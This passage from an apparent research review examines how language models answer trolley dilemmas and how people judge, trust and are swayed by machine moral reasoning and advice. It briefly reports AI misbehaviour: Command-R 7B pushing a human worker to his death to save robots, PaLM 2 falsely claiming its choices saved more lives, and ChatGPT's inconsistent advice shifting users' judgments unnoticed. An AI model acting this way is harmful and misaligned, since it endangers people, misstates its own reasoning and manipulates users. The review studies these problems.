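A model that tossed a coin in both cases would average 0.67 on the dual-process list and 0.5 on the utility list, so it would look deontological. Singh and colleagues warn against comparing scores across lists. The models' choices are better evidence.

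Instructions did change many of those choices. The models switched to the action that the list required in 47–60% of the combinations of scenario and list, depending on the model, and chose the wrong action both times in another 14–27%. These results are hard to reconcile with the average scores, which rose by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a scenario set in a burning high-rise, Cohere's Command-R 7B was told to put humans first and had to choose between a maintenance worker and four prototype robots. It pushed the worker off the ledge and explained that the robots could then help with future human rescues. This failure shows a mismatch between reason and choice more clearly than Kohlberg's stages can.

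The refusals to push are harder to judge. Singh and colleagues see them as safety training overriding the instructions, and argue that a reliable model should be able to follow the priorities a setting requires. But a person ordered to follow a strict utilitarian rule might also refuse to push, and many people would respect them for it. A model that adopts any morality on request has no settled view of its own, which is one of the difficulties the roadmap raises. Snoswell and colleagues ask for "reasonable steerability", meaning that users can steer a model within the bounds of common sense. Philosophers disagree about whether pushing the man falls within those bounds.

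### Do trolley answers predict conduct?

None of these studies compared the same models' answers to trolley cases with their conduct in realistic tasks, so they don't show how well the answers predict conduct. Indirect evidence suggests they may predict it poorly. Snoswell and colleagues cite research on alignment failures as showing that a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with imaginary money suggests the same.

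Even among written dilemmas, a model's answer to one is an imperfect guide to its answer to another. Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues gave 14 models five medical versions of the trolley problem in *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*. Some models were inconsistent, and every model sometimes gave the utilitarian answer. CORDA's models mostly chose to save more people in the switch case but not in the surgeon case, so anyone predicting their surgeon answers from their switch answers would usually have been wrong.

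A proper study would give a few dozen models the trolley cases in several wordings, then give them tasks such as handling customer records or sorting patients, without telling them that the tasks involved ethics. Only two of the 69 studies in Snoswell and colleagues' survey let models act in an interactive setting.

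## How people judge a machine that chooses, advises or persuades

To study how people react to a machine's answers, researchers mostly use vignette experiments, in which people read a short story about a machine and judge the machine without encountering a real one. The story can feature a robot that nobody knows how to build yet, and the experiment doesn't have to put anyone in danger.

### A robot at the switch

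*Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports the two best-known experiments of this kind, run online with 316 people. In the story, either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is checking the rail switches in a coal mine and spots four miners in a train with no brakes. The train will kill them when it hits a wall. Diverting it onto a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there in a headset. Participants then learn whether or not the repairman or robot diverted the train.

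The researchers asked about permissibility, wrongness and blame, which are easy to confuse. People can judge whether it is permissible to divert the train before they know what the repairman or robot chose. Wrongness concerns that choice. Blame concerns whoever made it, and also depends on their reasons and whether they could have done otherwise. Someone might think the repairman should have diverted the train but hardly blame him for freezing.

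Far fewer of the participants called the sacrifice morally wrong when the robot made it than when the repairman did. They blamed the repairman considerably more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot about equally for either choice. The evidence for a difference in permissibility is weaker. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed 127 answers from the first experiment and found that 73.5% allowed the robot to divert the train and 65.4% allowed the human to, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

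Researchers call this difference in blame the human-robot asymmetry. They usually describe it as a reversal, in which people blame humans more for making the sacrifice and robots more for failing to make it. Blaming the robot equally for either choice is a weaker result, and the distinction matters for the later studies.

### Later tests of the asymmetry

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports three more experiments with nearly 2,000 online workers. In the first, the asymmetry appeared when workers read that the agent decided to "switch the train onto the side rail", but not when they read "direct the train toward the single miner", although the outcome was identical.

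The second experiment, the largest of the three, did not reproduce the asymmetry even with the neutral wording. People blamed both the human and the robot more for acting. In the third, the agent had to open a chute and drop a heavy cart in front of the train, and the asymmetry returned. For the version without pictures, Malle and Scheutz report a p-value of 0.031, but this appears to come from a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.06, just short of the conventional threshold for significance. Their claim that two of the three experiments showed the asymmetry is therefore slightly overstated.

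Komatsu and colleagues then tested whether the asymmetry was limited to Americans. They gave the switch story to 503 people in Japan. Later they gave the chute story to people in both countries and analysed 712 Japanese and 422 American answers. The asymmetry was similar in the two countries, although not statistically significant in the American sample alone.

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported a different pattern. The researchers told 195 students about either a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program" facing the switch case. The students blamed the AI more than the human (44.0 against 31.6 on a 100-point scale), whether or not it diverted the trolley. A later experiment gave 236 students both the switch and the footbridge case.

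The table gives average blame in the switch and chute cases from these studies. Higher numbers mean more blame.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Machine acts | Machine does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, switch, mechanical-looking robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| 2016, chute, robot without a picture | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 2021, switch, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
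| 2021, chute, Japan and US | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |
| 2023, switch, AI program | 31.4 | 31.9 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| 2023, switch, AI program, later experiment | 47.7 | 34.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

The first row is the only one in which the robot got clearly more blame for doing nothing than for acting. In both experiments from 2021, people blamed both the robot and the human more for acting. In most rows, though, acting adds more to a human's blame than to a machine's. In the fourth row, for example, it adds 27 points for the human and 19 for the robot.

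The last row also shows this pattern, although the statistical test was not significant and Zhang and colleagues don't remark on it. In that later experiment, the AI did not get significantly more blame than the human, so the evidence that people blame an AI more than a human whatever it does comes from a single experiment with 195 students. Students in the later experiment did rate the AI's behaviour in the switch case as less permissible than the human's, but the first experiment found no such difference.

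The asymmetry is probably real but small. Komatsu and colleagues cite an average effect size of 0.25, which psychologists would usually call small, across earlier American studies with more than 3,000 participants. An effect of that size will often fail to show up in a single experiment.

### Why people might excuse a human

The evidence counts against one explanation of the asymmetry, that people hold robots to a stricter duty to save the greater number. In the chute case, Americans found the sacrifice about as permissible for a robot (54.8%) as for a human (56.8%), while Japanese participants found it more permissible for the robot (50.6%) than for the human (39.7%). If a stricter duty explained the blame, the asymmetry should have been much stronger in Japan, but it did not differ significantly between the countries.

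Komatsu and colleagues suggest instead that people can easily imagine being the repairman, so they understand why he would hesitate to kill someone and excuse him, but that they find it harder to imagine being a robot. This fits their results, in which people blamed the human and the robot about equally for acting but blamed the robot more for doing nothing.

It seems to fit the 2016 results less well, because there the biggest difference was in blame for acting. But the studies handled some participants differently. Typically, between a fifth and a third of participants say that it makes no sense to blame a robot, or that its programmers are to blame. Komatsu and colleagues removed these people, whereas the 2016 averages include them. Many of them set the robot's blame to zero, which lowers its average blame both for acting and for not acting. This makes the amount of blame for a robot hard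 to compare between studies, but it has less effect on the difference in blame between acting and not acting.

Komatsu and colleagues also looked separately at participants who had said the sacrifice was permissible and then read that the agent did nothing. In both countries, these participants blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human. Komatsu and colleagues describe them as seeing inaction as violating a norm. That doesn't follow, since someone can think an act is allowed without thinking it is required. The gap is still the largest in their data, and we would expect it if people make excuses for a hesitant human but not for a hesitant robot.

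### Why the studies disagree

Wording may explain part of the conflict with the 2023 study. Zhang and colleagues say they told students that the agent did or did not "direct the trolley toward the single person". This wording closely resembles the one that removed the asymmetry in 2016.

The kind of machine also differed. An "artificial intelligence program" has no body, and when Malle and Scheutz included such an AI, people judged it much as they judged the human. Malle and Scheutz suspect that most people have no clear picture of an AI and so judge it as they would judge anyone. But this wouldn't explain why the students in 2023 blamed the AI more than the human. Including people who refuse to blame machines wouldn't explain it either, because that should have lowered the AI's blame.

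In the footbridge case, Zhang and colleagues found no difference in how students judged a human and an AI. Students blamed both more for pushing the man than for leaving him alone. The researchers propose, in line with Greene's dual-process account, that a push provokes an emotional reaction so strong that people stop considering who did it, but they did not measure emotion. It is also unclear how the students imagined a computer program pushing someone off a bridge.

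Hristova and Grinberg, in *Should Robots Kill?* (2015), avoided this problem by having every agent press a button. A runaway trolley threatens five workers, and the button drops another worker onto the rails. In one version his body stops the trolley, and in the other the heavy container he is standing on stops it. The agent is a man, an automated control system, or a humanoid robot that thinks and feels exactly as people do but is made of inorganic material.

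The 159 participants rated the sacrifice as more permissible for the robot and the control system (both 4.5 out of 7) than for the man (3.7). Blame ratings were 3.1 for the man, 3.0 for the control system and 2.4 for the robot, but no two of these differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Hristova and Grinberg suggest that people held the control system's designers responsible. The researchers asked only about agents who made the sacrifice, so the results can't show whether people blame a robot for doing nothing.

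People found the sacrifice less acceptable when the man's body was used to stop the trolley, and there was no sign that this mattered more for one kind of agent than another. When asked what the agent should do, 84% chose the sacrifice if the death was a side effect and 66% if it was the means. So people seem to apply at least part of the distinction behind double effect to machines.

These trolley stories are also limited because saving more people always requires acting. *Innocence over utilitarianism* avoids this with a rescue dilemma in which doing nothing is not an option. In its eight experiments with 3,752 people, participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. This result counts against inferring from the switch case that the public wants robots to maximise the number of survivors.

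### What the robot looks like

Malle and Scheutz gave some participants drawings along with the same story. The asymmetry appeared when the drawing showed a mechanical-looking robot, but people judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human. In the first experiment, participants blamed the mechanical robot 7 points more for doing nothing than for acting, and blamed the humanoid robot 10 points less for doing nothing than for acting.

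They conclude that a robot's appearance affects moral judgments. However, the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), the same problem that critics found in the experiment with the mice. The drawings may well matter, but this study is not strong evidence that they do.

Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, instead showed 624 people a photograph of a human or one of four robots and asked them to rate the agent's decisions in the footbridge case and several similar dilemmas. The "uncanny valley" is the idea that people are comfortable with robots that look like machines but unsettled by those that look almost human.

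People rated the sacrifice as less moral when one of the two creepiest robots made it than when a human or a pleasant-looking robot did. They also rated refusing as more moral when the creepy robots did it. These effects were small, and some only just reached statistical significance. The agent's choice affected the ratings far more than its appearance did.

The results don't fit the uncanny valley neatly either. The most human-looking robot was the creepiest, but the effect came mostly from the second creepiest, which looks very mechanical. Malle and Scheutz would have classed it with the robots that people blame only lightly for making the sacrifice. Laakasuo thinks the dilemmas are the most likely reason for the conflict, because the decision-maker in his stories is usually personally involved in the killing. He also asked how moral the decision was, not how much blame the agent deserved.

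In a second study, 221 visitors to a Finnish library saw computer-generated faces that ranged from human to robot. Appearance had no effect on their ratings, and Laakasuo infers that pictures have to be realistic to have one. But whether the agent made the sacrifice had no significant effect on these ratings either, although it had a very large effect in the first study, which used mostly the same dilemmas. Something other than the pictures must have differed between the two studies, so the second is weak evidence of how realistic a picture has to be.

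### Whether a machine should decide at all

People might prefer that a robot at the switch divert the train but still not want a robot to make the decision. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked people how acceptable it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. On a five-point scale, the human driver received an average rating of 4.33 and the computer program 2.80.

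Good results did not remove this aversion. In one story, either a colonel or a computer system orders a missile strike. Even when the strike killed a terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders, people found it less acceptable for the computer to decide than for the colonel. The same was true when a medical system approved a risky operation that saved a boy from paralysis.

Bigman and Gray argue that people object partly because machines seem unable to think fully or to feel. Participants who saw less of a mind in the decision-maker tended to find its role less acceptable, but this is only a correlation. When the researchers gave the medical system an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people found it hardly more acceptable than a flat-voiced version (2.43 against 2.29, a difference that could be chance). The test was weak because participants rated even the emotional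 version only about 2 out of 5 for its capacity to feel.

Two other changes had more effect, one of which was giving the machine a smaller role. Out of 100 people, 4 wanted the medical system to decide about the operation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the system's recommendation.

People were also more willing to choose a machine with a better record than the doctor's. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of people chose the machine. When the machine's rate rose to 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose the machine, while 28% still preferred a doctor who failed five times as often. But the higher rate helped only when people compared the two directly. When each participant read about either the doctor or the machine, and also learned that the average doctor succeeds 75% of the time, a 95% success rate did not make the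 machine significantly more acceptable. A hospital that announced only its own system's success rate might therefore persuade few patients.

### Trust in a machine that advises

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) studied which moral advice people trust, in four experiments with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read advice from either human experts or artificial moral advisers, which are AI systems built to help people decide what is right. The advice covered one dilemma about killing someone as a means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group in hiding, and one about causing a death as a side effect, such as diverting poisonous gas from a room of patients to a room with one person in it.

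Some advisers said that killing one person would have better consequences overall, and others said that the duty not to kill applies even when killing has good consequences. The reasons they gave were short and similar in length. Otherwise, people might prefer one adviser simply for giving a fuller argument.

Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them in future, and put more blame on anyone who followed their advice. They trusted utilitarian advisers less when the killing was a means and more when it was a side effect. Most of that difference could come from people trusting advisers who agree with them, since 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases and 42% did in the means cases. Agreement predicted trust far more strongly than whether the adviser was human. Once Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, people trusted the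 advisers who rejected the sacrifice more in both kinds of case.

This preference was not clearly stronger for AI than for humans, so people seem to trust a machine that gives utilitarian advice less for two separate reasons, because it is a machine and because its advice is utilitarian. Myers and Everett also found that people expect AI to make utilitarian decisions, but someone can expect a machine to recommend smothering the baby and still distrust it for doing so.

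Even after agreeing with an AI adviser, people were less confident that they would agree with it next time than people who had agreed with a human adviser. They apparently thought good advice from a machine was more likely to be a fluke.

### Giving a justification

A robot that people disagree with might regain some trust by defending its choice. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* distinguishes an explanation, which tells people why the robot acted, from a justification, which also tells them what norms or values the action upheld. "I diverted the train because it was about to hit four people" is an explanation, and adding "and we should save as many lives as we can" makes it a justification.

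In three experiments with 3,596 people, justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who thought that the robot had done the wrong thing. These people went on blaming the robot for that choice while trusting its general competence more. This is useful if the robot is competent. But a justification costs nothing to produce, and a badly designed robot could offer the same one. The experiments therefore don't show that the trust was deserved. (Researchers have also measured blame after people talked with a robot in person, which is a different test.)

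### A machine that argues, pleads or lies

A machine could also try to persuade someone who hasn't asked for advice. Stock, Guerini and Pianesi, in *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (2016), asked how far it may go. In their footbridge story, Alex stands next to a very large man on the bridge as the trolley approaches. In one version, a stationmaster shouts over an intercom, urging Alex to push the man. In the other, an intelligent surveillance system does so.

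The voice might give a plain argument, tell a lie, or appeal to positive or negative emotions. There was also a switch story and a catastrophe story, in which pushing the man would prevent an epidemic that would kill half the world's population. The researchers asked 124 Italian psychology students whether each message was morally acceptable:

| Method of persuasion | Share who found it acceptable |
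|---|---|
| Argument | 57% |
| Lie | 55% |
| Appeal to positive emotion | 37% |
| Appeal to negative emotion | 24% |

Surprisingly, people found lying as acceptable as arguing, and much more acceptable than appealing to emotion. Stock and colleagues suggest that a liar takes on the responsibility, because Alex has been misled and can't be blamed for what he does. They did not test this explanation. A second study with 237 Americans produced the same ranking. People found messages less acceptable in the footbridge story (35%) than in the switch story (47%), but this gap is smaller than the usual one when people judge the act itself.

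Whether the persuader was a human or a machine made no detectable difference. Yet 81% of participants in the second study agreed that it is morally unacceptable for a machine to persuade people. This general objection did not predict how they judged particular messages.

Stock and colleagues conclude that people judge persuasion by a machine the same way as persuasion by a human. This may be right, and it fits Bigman and Gray's finding that people mind a machine less when a human makes the final decision. But each student in the first study judged only a human or only a machine. Bigman and Gray found that the machine's better record mattered only when people could compare it with the doctor's. People who heard the same lie from both a stationmaster and a surveillance system might well have judged the two differently.

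### From imagined machines to real ones

Vignettes can isolate a cause more cleanly than any real accident could. If two groups read the same story, except that one version has a repairman and the other a robot, any reliable difference between their answers must come from that change.

The difference is harder to interpret because readers have to imagine the robot themselves. When Komatsu and colleagues showed participants six pictures and asked which robot they had been imagining, the choices varied, and Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to pick certain machine-like robots. An engineer who wants to know how people would judge a particular robot can't tell from the participants' average judgment which robot they had in mind.

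The writer of a story also decides how much of a mind to give the robot. Malle and Scheutz's robot "determines" what will happen and "needs to decide". In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, a pattern in people's judgments of robots reversed once the experimenters removed references to mental states from the stories and clarified the question about responsibility. With a real robot, people would have to judge for themselves whether it decided anything, because no narrator would tell them that it weighed the options.

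Stock and colleagues go too far when they say that the general objection to persuasive machines plays no role in how people assess real systems. Their participants only read about a voice on an intercom, and nobody tried to persuade them of anything. The result shows that people's broad opinions about machines can be a poor guide to their specific judgments, even when both are about imagined machines. We have even less reason to expect those opinions to predict what someone does when a real machine is talking to them.

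For *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026) put four robot dilemmas on posters in a public space in Karlsruhe, Germany, and collected 65 written notes from passers-by. Many wanted a robot to immediately stop a child from running into traffic, but they hesitated to let one break up a school fight. Several said only humans should choose which patient to treat first. The researchers warn that people might reason differently with a real robot in front of them.

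Another limitation is that most of these experiments date from before people could talk to ChatGPT, and Malle and Scheutz expected reactions to change as robots became more familiar. Some patterns may last, such as excusing a human who hesitates to kill, but the exact amounts of blame and trust probably won't. The 2015 figures came from people who had hardly ever spoken to a machine, so they are probably a poor guide for designers now.

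## How people rate moral arguments written by machines

Once language models could write a competent paragraph about right and wrong, researchers could study reactions to real machine-written answers instead of asking people to imagine a machine. They could put the same moral question to people and to a model, hide who wrote each answer, and ask readers which answers they preferred. These blind ratings don't require agreement on the correct answer, because readers only compare a machine's answer with a person's.

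### The moral Turing test

A computer passes the Turing test if human judges cannot tell its replies from a person's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), in which judges read moral discussion from a person and a machine. If the judges cannot tell the two apart, the machine counts as morally intelligent, at least on some definitions.

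A machine could fail this test by giving answers much wiser than a person's, which would reveal that it was a machine. Allen and his colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judges say whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if its answers are at least as good as the person's. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports what seems to be the first systematic trial of either version, using modified forms of both.

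Arnold and Scheutz (2016) had already criticized the test in *Against the moral Turing test*, arguing that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's ethics. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by reasoning badly in a familiar way, so passing wouldn't show whether it behaves well. They would rather have engineers build machines whose decisions explicitly follow stated norms, so that people can verify them. This approach suits a program like HERA better than a language model.

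*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives an example of how imitation can mislead a judge who sees only one set of scenarios. Models' ratings had closely matched people's on 30 moral scenarios, but the match weakened when the researchers changed the wording in ways that altered the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models mostly rated the two campaigns alike.

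Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*. The test has the practical merit that people can run it on any machine that produces text, even if the developer keeps the machine's workings secret.

### GPT-4 against philosophy students

Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short answers explaining why some act was or was not wrong. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and none was a trolley case. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4, and the other was one of the best from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course. The researchers did not mention a machine at this stage, and only seven participants guessed that one was involved.

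Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students' answers, and agreed with them more often. They saw no clear difference in compassion. The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but modest. Scores for overall quality could range from −10, if a participant rated the machine's answer better in all ten pairs, to 10, if they rated the student's better in all ten. The median was −1.4, so a typical participant preferred the machine's answer in only one or two more pairs than the student's.

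The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Eighty percent of participants were right more than half the time, which about 38% would manage by guessing. Average accuracy was about 71%, not the 80% people often cite, and it ranged from 58% to 82% between pairs. GPT-4 therefore failed the original version of the test, though it passed the comparative one.

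People preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly on serious wrongs, such as the robbery, than on breaches of convention, such as the T-shirt, but they were slightly better at spotting the machine on the breaches of convention. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of its answers may have given it away, but if so, people should have spotted it most easily where they liked its answers most. Something other than quality was probably helping them.

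### GPT-4o against a professional

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In an earlier study by the same team, people also slightly preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans.

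In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out that some of these columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the data could have included Appiah's answers. They avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and they gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example of style.

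In the pilot study, readers who saw both GPT-4's advice and the columnist's, without names, found GPT-4's more useful 57% of the time. Readers who rated one piece of advice at a time found no significant difference. The 11 academics and clergy who chose between the two picked GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but the group was too small for such a nearly even split to show a preference. The results suggest that readers consider GPT-4's advice about as good as the columnist's rather than clearly better.

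### The switch and footbridge cases

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and universities in Geneva and Paris, used 60 dilemmas from Greene's research. Some had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others resembled the trolley problem's switch or footbridge case. Thirty people and two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and the newer text-davinci-003, answered each dilemma yes or no and gave a reason.

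Another 230 people each read about 46 of these answers. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reason. Unlike Aharoni's participants, they knew from the start that a machine had written some of the answers, and they earned a small bonus for every correct guess.

Readers guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. The newer model was easier to identify partly because it tended to repeat the question, beginning with something like "it is not appropriate to", and readers learned to recognise this. Guesses based on such habits provide little information about the moral quality of an answer.

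Readers had no overall preference for the human answers. They agreed more with the human answers on questions without moral stakes, about equally with both on dilemmas like the switch case, and more with the models' answers on dilemmas like the footbridge case. When the two models were analyzed separately, only the newer one had a significant advantage on the footbridge-type dilemmas.

That advantage may have come from the model's verdicts rather than its arguments. In the footbridge group, text-davinci-003 endorsed the harmful act less often than people did. Readers tended to disagree with reasons that mentioned "lives" or "save" and to agree with reasons that mentioned "murder". A machine that nearly always refuses to push the man would do well with such readers even if it argued poorly. Garcia and colleagues did not sort the answers into utilitarian and deontological ones, so their results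 cannot show whether the verdicts or the arguments explain the advantage.

The human results are also fragile because they come from 30 people. The preprint, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), reported no significant difference between their answers to the switch and footbridge groups, but the published paper reports one.

### How much of the preference is style

A reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal states its conclusion in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). The original experiment left room for this explanation. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, and the researchers deliberately did not match the answers more closely because they wanted to keep the model's usual writing style. Afterwards, 70% of participants said the two sources differed in word choice, and 70% said they differed in length.

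The two answers about the robbery show how hard it is to separate style from substance. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 referred to a "right to safety and personal autonomy". A reader could prefer GPT-4's answer because it names the principle at stake or because it sounds educated.

The obvious remedy is to rewrite the same argument in a different style and collect new ratings. Garcia and colleagues came close to this when they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's reasons in simple language, with fewer than 120 characters and an occasional spelling mistake. Readers then found the machine harder to spot, though they still did better than chance. Those in the footbridge group also no longer leaned towards its answers.

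This is weaker evidence for the style explanation than it first appears. The older model's original answers were not significantly preferred in the footbridge group either. The clear preference was for the newer model's answers, which nobody rewrote. Cutting an argument to 120 characters is also likely to remove some of its reasoning. In the original answers, length, spelling mistakes and use of the first person did not predict whether readers agreed.

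Style probably explains part of why readers preferred GPT-4 to the students, whose texts differed most from GPT-4's. It is less likely to explain why GPT-4 did about as well as Appiah when imitating him, though Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their readers judged the advice and the writing together.

### The real author and the supposed author

Garcia and colleagues also compared the answers by who readers *thought* had written them. In all three groups of dilemmas, readers agreed more with the answers they attributed to people. This was true even in the footbridge group, where they agreed more with the answers that actually came from machines.

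Both can be true at once because readers often guess wrong. Suppose they read 100 answers from each source and identify 70 of each correctly. The numbers below are invented to show how this could work:

| Actual author | Readers think a human wrote it | Readers think a machine wrote it | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Agree with 42 of 70 | Agree with 12 of 30 | 54 of 100 |
| Machine | Agree with 24 of 30 | Agree with 42 of 70 | 66 of 100 |
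| Both | 66 of 100 | 54 of 100 | |

These readers agree more with the machine's answers (66 against 54) and with the answers they credit to humans (also 66 against 54). Garcia and colleagues describe their own readers similarly, as people who like a machine's moral judgments but don't credit them to a machine.

Their data support this description only when the results for the two models are combined. In the footbridge group, readers of the newer model's answers significantly preferred the machine, but their guesses about authorship made no significant difference to their agreement. Readers of the older model's answers did not significantly prefer the machine, but their guesses did make a significant difference.

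Readers may have marked an answer down because they thought a machine had written it, or they may have disliked the answer first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they call an anti-AI bias, but their experiment cannot rule out the second because it left readers to form their own beliefs about who wrote each answer.

Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned readers to see advice from GPT-4 and Appiah with or without the authors' names. In their main experiment, with 642 people, readers preferred GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when the names were hidden and 46.8% when they were visible. The advice was identical in both conditions, so showing the names caused the drop of about seven points. This agrees with Myers and Everett's finding that people trust moral advice less when it comes from an AI.

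A third group chose between a human expert and an AI such as ChatGPT before seeing any advice, and picked the AI only 27.4% of the time. This group said whom they would rather hear from, while the others said which advice was more useful. Meincke and colleagues accept that the different question may explain some of the difference in results, so the comparison may overstate how much reading good advice reduces people's aversion to machines.

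All these figures come from models that companies have since replaced. Garcia and colleagues expect that the effect of believing a machine wrote something will last longer than the other effects, because it depends on readers' attitudes to machines rather than on how well a particular model writes.

### Soundness and persuasion

Readers' ratings do not measure whether an argument is sound, which requires true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Almost everyone already thinks that armed robbery is wrong, so a reader can approve of a paragraph condemning it without examining the reasoning. PaLM 2 falsely claimed that its choices would lead to fewer deaths, which would have sounded reasonable to anyone who did not go back and count. Readers also cannot tell from the paragraph whether the stated reason played any part in how the model reached its verdict.

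Aharoni and colleagues worry that language models may produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk that aims to persuade without regard for the truth, and that people may accept it as moral guidance. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that his study tested whether readers find advice useful, not whether AI has moral capabilities. To test whether ratings depend on soundness, researchers could plant an error in half of the well-written arguments and see whether their ratings fall. If they didn't, readers couldn't rely on high ratings to rule out bad advice.

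Ratings are an equally poor measure of persuasion. Someone who already opposes pushing the man off the footbridge will probably agree with an argument against it, but the argument has not changed their mind. To test whether an argument can change minds, an experimenter has to know what people thought beforehand and include some who disagreed with it. People who like a chatbot's moral answers may also not want more of them. Aharoni's participants preferred GPT-4's answers, but after learning where they came from, they rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

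## Experiments on moral advice from chatbots

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's advice changes people's minds by randomly assigning the advice each person reads and comparing the groups' answers. Several teams have run such experiments since ChatGPT's release. Advice moved people's answers in nearly all of them, but the size of the effect varies a lot. Why people follow the advice is less clear.

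### ChatGPT's contradictory advice

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied the wording and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023).

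The researchers kept three answers of each kind and ran the experiment a week later. Each of the 1,851 American participants read about either the switch case or the footbridge case, saw a screenshot of one answer, and then judged whether the sacrifice was right. Some participants saw the answer attributed to ChatGPT, which the researchers introduced as an AI-powered chatbot, while others saw the same words attributed to a "moral advisor".

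In a follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report that 63% of people in the footbridge case accepted the push when ChatGPT's answer favoured the sacrifice, and 25% did when it opposed the sacrifice. For the moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. The advice therefore determined which side had the majority. It also shifted answers in the switch case, though less. Ostermaier told Jørgensen (2023), in *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*, that he and his colleagues had a hunch that people are easier to influence when they are unsure what to do, and that the footbridge case is the harder of the two.

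These results come only from the 767 people (41%) who could afterwards identify both their adviser and the advice. The researchers registered this rule in advance, and it is reasonable because advice is unlikely to influence people who haven't taken it in. But participants answered the questions about the adviser and advice after giving their own judgment, so someone who had rejected the advice might misremember it as agreeing with them and be excluded. The remaining sample would then contain too many people who had followed the advice, making it look more influential than it was.

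If ChatGPT's advice had no influence in the footbridge case, the figures of 63% and 25% could arise only if people who agreed with the advice were about 2.3 times as likely to pass the check as people who disagreed. That seems unlikely, but the check excluded 59% of the participants, so the true shift could well be smaller than 38 points.

### Whether people notice the influence

Participants also said whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. On its own, this is weak evidence that people don't notice the influence. Suppose that 44 in every 100 people would have accepted the push without any advice. The advice would then need to change the minds of only 19 in every 100 people in each group to raise acceptance to 63% in one and lower it to 25% in the other. The remaining 81 would be right that it made no difference to them.

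The better evidence comes from participants' own accounts of how they would have judged without the advice. The researchers reversed the judgment of everyone who said they would have judged differently. Because chance decided who got which advice, the two groups should have given about the same answers without it. If the 19 people in each 100 knew that the advice had changed their minds, reversing their answers would bring both groups back to 44%.

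The answers participants thought they would have given without the advice still differed according to the advice they had received, in both trolley cases and for both advisers. The gap shrank significantly in only one of the four comparisons, the footbridge case with the moral adviser. Many of the people whom the advice had influenced evidently believed they would have held the same view anyway.

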